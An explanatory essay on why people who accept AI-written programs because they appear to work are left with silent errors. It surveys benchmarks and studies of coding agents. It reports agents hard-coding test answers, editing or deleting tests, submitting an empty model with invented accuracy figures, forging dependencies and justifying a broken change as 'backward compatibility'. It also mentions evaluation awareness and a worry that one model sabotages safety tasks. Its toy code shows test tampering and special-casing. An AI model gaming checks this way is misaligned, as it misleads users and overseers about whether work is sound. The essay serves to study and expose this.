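Even beginners in Python can read some code. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), which studied people who could read the database queries an AI wrote for them, proposes a more direct experiment in which researchers would plant queries that run but return wrong results, and see whether people who can't read the queries notice.

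Letting people follow the work as it happens might help them find errors. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 16 Excel users, mostly graduate students, tried two versions of an AI agent. One completed the whole task and then summarised what it had done. The other paused at each important step, explained it, and showed the formula and the cells involved. With the second version, participants could explain the agent's work in more depth, and several said they had noticed problems they would otherwise have missed.

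The measured gains in finding errors were small. An average of 2.12 issues were found per session with the step-by-step version, including some that the tool pointed out, compared with 1.75 with the other version. Participants met about half of the task's requirements with either version. One participant trusted the step-by-step agent more and so felt less need to check its work thoroughly.

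## Why do errors survive repeated attempts at a fix?

Someone who misses an error in one version of a program will often run several more versions before stopping. Siddeeq and colleagues found this kind of loop in 57% of their sources, more than any other way of working. More rounds don't necessarily make a program safer, because the user asks for another only when she notices a problem. Repeated attempts therefore remove visible failures but can leave silent errors untouched.

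### What the acceptance loop selects

Imagine that the agent writes a completely new program in each round. With probability *p* the program is correct, with probability *s* it is silently wrong, and otherwise it is visibly broken, so the user rejects it and asks for another. In any round, the chance that she accepts the program is *p* + *s*, and the chance that she accepts a correct one is *p*. So the program she eventually accepts is correct with probability

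*p* / (*p* + *s*).

More rounds make a user more likely to end up with a program she accepts, but they don make that program more likely to be correct, because this formula doesn't include the number of rounds. After *N* rounds, the share of users who have accepted a correct program is *p*/(*p* + *s*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *s*)^*N*).

The table shows this calculation for 100 users when *p* and *s* are both 0.1. These values are illustrative, not measured, and the results are rounded.

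| Rounds so far | Accepted a correct program | Accepted a silently wrong program | Still have a visibly broken program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | 51 |
| 5 | 34 | 34 | 33 |
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 11 |

In every row, half of the accepted programs are wrong, but the number of people relying on a wrong program grows from 10 to 45. Most of the 80 people who have a program they know not to use after one round have one that seems to work after ten.

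In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves a more general version of the formula for a system that generates many answers and picks one at random from those that pass a check. This version also covers checks that sometimes reject correct answers. As the number of answers grows, the success rate levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct.

In this model, accepted programs are more likely to be correct only if the ratio of *p* to *s* rises. If the user learned to notice half of the silent errors, *s* would fall to 0.05 and two thirds of the accepted programs would be correct. An agent with *p* = *s* = 0.5 would save users a lot of time because it would never produce a visible failure, but half of the accepted programs would still be wrong.

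### When each round edits the last one

Real agents usually edit the existing program instead of starting again, so the rounds are not independent. Suppose a program has one visible fault. In each round, the agent repairs it with probability 0.3, hides it with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves it visible. These probabilities are also invented. If the user continues until the fault is no longer visible, the chance that the agent only hid it is 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or a quarter. With three such faults, the chance that the agent repaired all of them is 0.75³, or about 42%, so most accepted programs would contain at least one hidden fault.

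The first version of the volunteer's donation tracker showed a red error message when she entered £20. An agent could repair the step that saves the donation, or it could make the page ignore the error. Either change would make the message disappear. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) calls the second kind of change "symptom suppression", in which the patch hides the signal that a test relies on but the program still behaves wrongly. The researchers told an AI model to write such patches, so the paper does not show how often agents write them unprompted.

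Agents sometimes treat the symptom without being told to. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 programming tasks that needed only a simple fix but that no agent had solved. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in 10 they either patched the place where the problem appeared instead of its cause or misjudged how far the fix should reach. In one task, the resolution of a chart doubled when someone saved and reloaded it. The correct fix changed three lines in the code that saves charts, but the agent changed four files in the code that displays them. The agents' fixes passed their own tests. Because the study covered only tasks that every agent had failed, it can't show how common such fixes are.

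A hidden fault can be worse than a visible one. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a patch that blocks the demonstration of a security bug but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance.

A new round can also undo earlier work, as with the dropped rule about conference speakers. When Vir and colleagues had the same three AI systems turn a task board into a whiteboard, the cards in all three versions stopped showing their status. In one version, linking task A to B and then A to C silently produced a chain from A to C to B. Participants in *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation* (2026) reported that the AI sometimes broke earlier requirements to satisfy the latest prompt. When the AI got stuck in a loop of failed revisions, the experts fixed the code themselves, but novices rarely edited it.

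If each attempted fix had a 5% chance of adding a silent error elsewhere in the program, ten attempts would add at least one error about 40% of the time. Under that assumption, more attempts would make the accepted program worse. How much this matters depends on how often agents break working features, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026), in *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, found that corrections rarely broke working features. They used three code editors with built-in agents to generate 48 web applications of five types, mostly with Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model. On average, the applications needed between 1.1 and 1.7 rounds of correction, depending on the editor. Corrections broke working features in only two of the five types.

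These results are encouraging, but a non-programmer would find it hard to copy the method. After each round, the researchers tried the pages, ran tests on the server, and restarted the application to see whether it had kept its data. They then sent the agent a list of every error with the expected behaviour, and told it to change nothing else. Marceca and colleagues point out that a developer can forward an error message as it is, but when a button does nothing, the developer has to investigate before they can describe the problem usefully.

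### How little a few tries prove

The probability of a silent error depends on how thoroughly the user checks the program, as well as on the agent that wrote it. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing five random tests. The user would need to run 59 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Suppose a user initially thinks a program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 5% of inputs. Five successful tries raise the probability that it is perfect only from 50% to 56%, because the faulty program would probably have passed too.

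These figures are illustrative, and they overstate how well most real testing finds errors because people don't choose inputs at random. A hundred more practice donations like the volunteer's five would not have exposed the problem with "1,250", and entering the same five in every new version mainly confirms that those five still work.

### Plausible patches

Researchers ran into the same problem before language models could write useful code. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined three programs that repair other programs automatically. Each generates many possible changes to faulty code and keeps those that make the code pass a set of tests. Qi and colleagues call a patch "plausible" if the repaired program gives the right output for every input in those tests. A plausible patch can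 still be wrong for other inputs.

GenProg, the best-known of the three, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found that it had produced a correct patch for only two.

For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches was plausible. GenProg had accepted them because some tests checked only whether the program finished without signalling an error, and ignored its output. Qi and colleagues call such a test a "weak proxy", and relying on one is very close to accepting a program because it runs. The other 18 defects had plausible patches, which passed the tests, but for 16 of these defects the patches were still wrong.

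Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality, in some cases creating new security holes. Deleting a feature is an easy way to stop it from crashing, and nobody notices if the tests don't use it. To demonstrate this, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three, slightly more than GenProg in both cases.

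They also reran GenProg with better tests that exposed its wrong patches, and it then produced no patches at all. The better tests stopped it from accepting wrong patches but couldn't help it find correct ones. Similarly, a non-programmer who gets better at testing but uses a weak agent might end up with a program that never seems finished, though that is still better than using a wrong one.

Agents have continued to produce plausible patches that are wrong, even though current agents are far more capable than GenProg, whose search Qi and colleagues describe as often little better than random. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) studied three agents' patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source software. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed when the researchers ran all of the developers' tests,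 according to a summary in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025). The researchers also generated new tests and found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the human developers' fix. Different behaviour is not always wrong, so the second figure is not an error rate. Both figures predate the current models.

### Trying again with an imperfect check

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied language models that repeatedly write short Python functions until one passes an imperfect verifier, a check that sometimes accepts wrong answers. They used two collections of programming tasks with fairly limited tests, then ran the accepted functions through much larger sets of held-out tests. One accepted function was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also removed their decimals. The original tests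 missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

No number of attempts could raise a model's accuracy above the share of its accepted functions that were correct. That share was lower for weaker models. Even with unlimited attempts, many of them could not match the accuracy that GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, reached in one.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that functions accepted after many attempts were more likely to be wrong. This is consistent with the simple formula, which describes a single task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks tend to succeed early, so most tasks that need many attempts are hard.

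In a simple model based on measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The language model writes a correct function 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones, and the tests accept a quarter of the wrong functions. Of the functions accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. The figure rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third. A user can't see whether her request is hard for the agent, but repeated failures suggest that it is.

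The best number of attempts also depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a wrong function does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the four models that Stroebl and colleagues compared do best with at most five attempts, even if attempts are free. If errors are harmful enough, it is better to make no attempts at all.

Mathematical problems show a similar pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts recheck solutions that an automatic check had accepted. The experts judged 28% of the solutions wrong for problems that had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. The solutions were not programs and the models were small, so only the trend is relevant here.

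The errors that stronger models still make may be harder to notice. Iyengar found that on one of the collections used by Stroebl and colleagues, 31% of the wrong functions written by GPT-4o passed the original tests, compared with 1.5% of those written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model. GPT-4o could still have a lower overall error rate, because it writes far fewer wrong functions.

Starting from scratch can help when an agent is stuck. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that further vague requests for improvement rarely worked if a model had not produced correct code within three or four turns. In *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025), well-timed fresh starts raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 73% to 83%. But a fresh start doesn't improve the user's check. Switching to another model may not help much, since different models often fail on the same problems. Iyengar reports a correlation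 of 0.80 between the success rates of two models from different companies across mathematics problems.

### SpecBench

Single functions and small fixes are much simpler than a whole application. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far test results can overstate the quality of larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines).

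For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which check features one at a time. An average of 93 held-out tests mostly check the same features in combination. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can select records, join two tables and group the results, while a held-out test might check all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference version passes both sets of tests.

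Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 35 percentage points.

The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with many models. In about 2,000 runs, a separate search program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and decided which version to build on. This essentially automated the process of asking for changes and accepting the result, with far more checks than most people would carry out.

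Almost all the agents got near-perfect scores on the visible tests, so those scores were little help in telling which programs were good. Claude Code had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods. Models that did better on a general knowledge exam had smaller gaps, but even the strongest still had one. The versions tested, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest, and current agents should do better if the trend has continued.

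The gap was also larger for bigger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The worst-case gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), since some small programs have parts that interact in difficult ways, while some large ones divide into separate pieces. The size trend is fairly good news for the volunteer, whose donation tracker is small, though her five practice donations were a much less thorough check than 59 tests.

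Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew. Extra steps gave the agents time to make real improvements, but also to find shortcuts that raised only the visible score. In an earlier study by the same team, about making code run faster, the difference between success on the visible measure and success in realistic use grew from 26 points at the 10th step to 58 points at the 100th.

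One shortcut came from a task to build a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the programs in the visible tests through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its own "compiler" only matched each test program to its stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program chose the lookup table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. A person who always keeps the version with the fewest visible problems could make the same mistake.

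One obvious remedy, letting the agent see tests of combined features too, had mixed results. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested newer models on a series of requests for the same software and found a more modest benefit. Tests of behaviour that had to keep working raised the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by four to five points.

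### Is the whole gap reward hacking?

The lookup table is a clear case of reward hacking, because it satisfies the tests without compiling anything. But Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. Agents far more often wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its code for grouping results could not find the columns that its code for joining tables had added.

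Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent was not deliberately cheating in such cases, but they still count them as reward hacking because the agent was working towards a high visible score. Ordinary incompleteness seems at least as good an explanation. An honest programmer who ran out of time would probably leave a similar gap, since features are easier to build one at a time than to combine. The researchers' own experiment with richer tests supports this explanation, and they conclude that the combinations were hard to implement on several tasks.

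In the main experiments, every agent saw the visible tests. A better experiment would give some agents only the specification and others both the specification and the visible tests. If both groups had the same gap, working towards the visible tests could not be its cause.

The closest thing to such a comparison is a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers used a different collection of more than 900 test programs and did not optimise it for SpecBench. It still passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of this gap came from the compiler failing to reject invalid code, such as a call that passes three values to a function that takes two. The developers' tests had contained only valid programs, so they had not exposed the problem.

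Zhao and colleagues treat this as reward hacking too, but it is better described as a missing requirement. The case also shows that the gap can measure more than combinations of features, since 61 of the 299 held-out compiler tests check whether the program rejects invalid code. The median gap for autonomous agents on this task was 55 points. Working towards the visible tests may explain part of the difference, but so may the human supervision.

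The gap measures how much better a program looks than it is, which is what matters to someone who accepts programs by their visible behaviour. It doesn't measure overall quality, since a compiler that does not work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero. If a database can't group joined records, its user is equally badly off whether the agent exploited the tests or just didn't finish the job, but the cause matters more when she decides what to do next. A stronger agent or more time may complete an unfinished program, but more rounds against the same checks give an agent that exploits them more chances to do so.

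## When do agents tamper with tests or write code that fits only the tests?

SpecBench's lookup-table compiler was an extreme case of special-casing. Agents can also tamper with the tests or find an already published answer.

Suppose the volunteer's donation tracker comes with a test that "1,250" should be stored as 1250. The test fails because the program keeps only what stands before the comma:

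```python
def read_amount(text):
    return int(text.split(",")[0])    # "1,250" becomes 1

def test_thousands():
    assert read_amount("1,250") == 1250
```

The real repair is to remove the comma before reading the number. Test tampering would change the expected answer instead:

```python
def test_thousands():
    assert read_amount("1,250") == 1
```

Special-casing would add an exception for the one input in the test:

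```python
def read_amount(text):
    if text == "1,250":
        return 1250
    return int(text.split(",")[0])    # "3,400" still becomes 3
```

In both cases the agent can truthfully report that all tests pass. After the tampering, the volunteer would still see the error if she typed 1,250, but after the special-casing she would see the right amount, and only a different large donation would reveal the fault. "Special-casing" here includes code that directly outputs the expected values, which an Anthropic report quoted by Taucher (2025) on a programming forum calls "hard-coding". Anthropic's report uses "special-casing" only for solutions that are not general enough.

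If an agent solves a benchmark task by downloading the fix that an open-source project published years ago, its score is misleading, but the program may work perfectly.

### Why training on tests can favour shortcuts

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and software scores each attempt, often by running tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. A shortcut that passes the tests earns the same score as a real solution.

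How much this favours shortcuts depends on how hard the honest work is. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in a fraction *q* of its attempts, shortcuts pass with probability *c*, and honest attempts pass with probability *h*. Among the passing attempts, the share of shortcuts is

*qc* / (*qc* + (1 − *q*)*h*).

With invented values of *q* = 1% and *c* = 0.9, shortcuts make up 1% of the passes on an easy task where *h* is also 0.9, and 15% on a hard task where *h* is 0.05. If training simply made the next attempts resemble the passing ones, *q* on the hard task would rise to 15% after one round and 77% after two. Real training is less crude, and developers can penalise the shortcuts they detect. But the formula suggests that shortcuts should spread mainly on hard tasks, and that training can't reinforce a shortcut the model never tries.

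*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested whether agents take shortcuts when honest solutions exist. Thaman ran 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding missing records. The instructions didn't mention cheating or evaluation. As in many public benchmarks, the agents could read some of the files used for grading.

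In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50 MB log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. It found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, which took two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, worked out that the script never opened the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. A user who read only the report would have seen plausible numbers and no error message.

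Each task also had a harder version, with more data or tighter limits but the same shortcuts. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls (commands and similar actions) in the harder versions, up from 12. The table shows how often five of the models took a shortcut.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
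| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, which fits the idea that agents are more likely to take shortcuts when a task is harder to do honestly. The smallest figures are safer to read as "close to none" than as exact rates. Some task families have reported rates of 0.4% or 0.5%, but Thaman ran ten instances of each six-step family per model, so a single shortcut should be more than 1% of a family's steps.

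Rates also jumped when Thaman chained five steps together. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. Thaman thinks this makes shortcuts more tempting. Longer chains are also more work, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

The benchmark's best evidence on how training affects shortcut-taking comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two models share their architecture and initial training, but V3's later training relied mainly on example answers and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Thaman acknowledges that their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

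Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce the behaviour, using about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable check. Small open Qwen 3 models learned to exploit the checks very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. The researchers then trained models directly on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. Without being asked to cheat, GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, exploited about a quarter of the new checks, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. When asked to look for exploits, both exploited about 35%. So a model may rarely take a shortcut even when it can, and the same training can affect models quite differently.

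### When the test contradicts the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two existing benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass. The "one-off" version changed the answer a test required, for example from 4 to 5, while the written instructions still implied 4. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added one that contradicted it, so the same question had to have two different answers.

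Zhong and colleagues instructed agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent that obeyed would score zero, so the researchers count every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks made from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks made from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, which were short puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

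On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. Some of their programs counted how often they had been called so they could return a different answer the second time. In one case, GPT-5 created a type of value that counts as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

Small changes to the instructions greatly reduced cheating on the conflicting puzzles. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones, which told it to stop if a test was wrong and not to shape the code to pass. With the strict wording, o3's rate fell from above 85% to 33%. Wording mattered much less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%.

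Letting the agent hand the problem back to a person worked better there. GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This suggests that some of the cheating happened because agents had to keep submitting something.

Allowing several submissions had a smaller effect in the other direction, raising the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38%. It also raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but agents also did worse on the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests preserved honest performance and stopped the tampering, but it did not stop the special-casing.

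A program that passes an impossible task can still be correct. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly repaired a fault, confirmed the repair with a separate check, and then found a test that made no sense. It reversed the test and said so in its final summary. This disobeyed an explicit instruction, but the error was in the test.

In a task about database settings, Claude Opus 4.1 was told to stop using an outdated name for a setting. It first wrote code that correctly preferred the new name. When the altered test failed, it reversed the preference and justified the change as backward compatibility, meaning that older set-ups would keep working. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, but either way the agent had made a correct program wrong to pass a test. A non-programmer reading "maintains backward compatibility" would have no reason to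 object.

### Catching shortcuts on ordinary puzzles

Most tests are not deliberately wrong. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench puzzles and made cheating easy instead of making the tests wrong. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the problem, its own solution, the test cases and the script that ran them, and could edit any of these files. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per puzzle, without telling the agents.

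The table shows what three agents did on the 145 puzzles whose tests were fair.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files before testing | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Rule of thumb that skips the difficult cases | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
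| Deleted the test files after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Clear cheating was rare here, and honest failure was far more common. Claude Code's use of rules of thumb is harder to classify. One of its programs computed the answer for small inputs but printed 0 for all large ones, with a comment that most large cases probably had that answer. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned but not quite reward hacking, since a partial solution can be a reasonable best effort. It would be more reasonable if the program told the user when its output was a guess.

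The other nine puzzles had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem. In one, part of the answer could be any positive whole number, but the test accepted only 20250126. Codex hard-coded answers in four of the nine, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. Nine puzzles are too few to rank the agents, but hard-coding was far more common on these than on the fair puzzles. This fits the finding in *ImpossibleBench* that bad tests lead agents to take shortcuts.

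Someone who accepts programs because they work needs to know how many of the passing ones were sound. On the fair puzzles, about 70 of Claude Code's programs passed every visible test. Of these, one had hard-coded answers, six used a rule of thumb, and two were genuine attempts that failed a held-out test. About 114 of Codex's programs passed, of which one had hard-coded answers and one was a genuine attempt that failed a held-out test. Most of Claude Code's rule-of-thumb programs failed the visible tests, so a user would have rejected them.

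Gabor and colleagues also compared ways of catching shortcuts:

- **Held-out tests** raised false alarms when an honest program was too slow or missed an unusual case. They also missed three of Claude Code's rules of thumb, which passed everything because the puzzle's test cases were poorly chosen.
- **Checking for edited test files** caught tampering but can't detect special-casing. It also flagged Gemini CLI's deletions, which were probably just tidying up after the tests had passed.
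- **An AI judge** that read the problem and the finished program did best. In clear cases, held-out tests added very little to it.

The researchers manually reviewed the solutions that at least one of these methods had flagged, but only a sample of the rest, so the figures could still omit shortcuts that all three missed. The judge's task was also easy because each puzzle solution is one short file. When Zhong and colleagues had AI models look for cheating, the models caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks, which are more like a web application.

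### Are newer models better behaved?

Most of these results come from 2025 models, when cheating was easy to notice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that o3 and other leading models had cheated on its research-engineering tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways. Zhong and colleagues say this included replacing the function that tells the time to fool the scoring software. The Anthropic report that Taucher quotes says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hard-code answers and special-case tests.

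Rates have since fallen on the developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April, includes a test with impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20% when told not to, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on the card. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45%, or 37.5% when told not to. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, telling Mythos Preview not to cheat lowered its cheating rate to 3.8%, according to *Section 4a* of the same notes. But Opus 4.6 cheated more often with that instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%), so telling an agent not to cheat doesn't reliably help.

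OpenAI reports an even better result for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0.0% on a test that tried to tempt it into cheating on hard problems, according to Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI. That is a big improvement on GPT-5, but its size can't be calculated from the two models' scores because GPT-5's came from *ImpossibleBench*, a different test. OpenAI's test also covers only one kind of cheating. Transformer quotes someone who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is "very worried" that Astra sabotages safety-related tasks it doesn't like.

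Outside testers still find the newest models taking shortcuts. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a set of tempting tasks on Claude Fable 5.2 and found cheating in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the tasks, and two tasks accounted for most of its cases. In those cases, which at first looked like mistakes by the grading software, the model had described its solution using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. The difference changed what the solution did, and someone who can't read code has only the description to go by.

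Fable 5.2 also cheated less on one task after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

If the effect is real, a model may score low on a test partly because it detects that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a related figure from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the company's automated audits, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that influence a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the report gives little idea of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

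Cheating has probably fallen, because newer models cheat less than older ones when developers give both the same test. It is less certain how much of that fall carries over to ordinary work.

### Fetching the published fix

Some newer models seem to take another shortcut, copying an existing fix, more than older ones do. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, also consists of real faults that programmers have already fixed in public. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts at the benchmark by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 57% of them, the agent found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's stored history.

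Jain then removed the history and cut off most of the internet. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while Opus 4.6's fell by less than one point, so this behavior seems to have increased between the two models. GPT models showed no comparable increase, and their scores generally fell less.

Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and promotes its own benchmark as an alternative to public ones, so the company gains if people distrust the public scores. The study probably wasn't meant only to make Cursor look good, though, because the largest gap was for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, which dropped from 74.7% to 54.0%.

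"Reward hacking" may be too strong a term for copying a published fix, since a programmer who found one would normally use it. But when an agent copies, the benchmark no longer measures whether it could have worked out the fix alone, though often it could have. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a leading model that copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the site it had copied from, the model still solved 237 of those tasks.

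The trend may not have continued either. When Dan and colleagues left internet access open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 attempts, far below Jain's figure for Opus 4.8. But the two set-ups differed, and Jain notes that the amount of copying depends on the prompt. For example, the model copied more when told to keep working without stopping.

When the internet was blocked and agents couldn't download a dependency, a ready-made component that a program needs, some agents sometimes forged it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks by inventing the records that identify a genuine component or by altering the shared store of components. Opus 5 and an open model called Inkling also forged one. The programs passed their tests in the agent's workspace but failed when Dan and colleagues moved the agent's changes to a clean copy. Similarly, a non-programmer's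 application could work in the agent's preview and break on a real server, but the non-programmer would at least be able to see that failure.

These forgeries were rare. A strong agent seldom needs a shortcut when the task is fair and clearly described. Dan and colleagues had also found that many tasks in the original benchmark were unfair, often because the tests required something that wasn't in the instructions. Once the unfair tasks were repaired or removed and the shortcuts were blocked, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining tasks.

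### What carries over to someone with no tests

The volunteer has no folder of test cases, and a new donation tracker has no published fix for an agent to fetch. If an agent copies a well-tested login page from an existing project, that is probably good for her. So Jain's figures are alarming for benchmarks but provide little evidence about the program she will get.

Special-casing is a more serious risk. In the acceptance loop, the example that a user keeps trying serves as a test. If the volunteer reports that "1,250" goes in as 1, her report gives the agent the input she will try next. The agent could fix how the program reads all amounts or make only that amount work. Either way, she types 1,250 again, sees the right figure and moves on. No benchmark described here measures how often agents special-case a user's example, but EvilGenie's agents had the same opportunity with their visible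 test cases.

A mistaken complaint could have the same effect as one of Zhong and colleagues' altered tests. Suppose the volunteer adds up her notebook wrongly and tells the agent that a correct total of £185 should be £195. A good agent would show her the five amounts and ask her to check them. An agent that mainly tries to end the complaint could add £10 somewhere, and she would accept the program because it now matched her mistaken total. On the altered tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated much less when they could hand the problem back to a person. A non-programmer's agent can always ask her a question, but SWE-chat found that agents rarely do.

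Agents can also tamper with tests they wrote themselves. Changing these tests is often legitimate, because when the volunteer asks for new behaviour, tests of the old behaviour should change. To tell whether an agent deleted a test because it was out of date or because it kept failing, somebody has to know what the program should do and look at what the test checked.

Some of the conditions under which agents take shortcuts in benchmarks are also common in vibe coding. The streamer who pasted in 31 error messages in a row demanded another attempt each time and gave the agent no way to say that the approach was wrong. But allowing repeated submissions raised cheating by only five percentage points in *ImpossibleBench*, so repeated attempts alone probably don't make an honest agent cheat.

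These percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks where cheating was the only way to pass, but most requests can be met honestly. If cheating were the only way to pass on one request in 50, and the agent cheated on half of those, it would cheat on 1% of all requests. That figure is a guess, because none of these studies counted how often real users make such requests. Tests could also understate cheating if models behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

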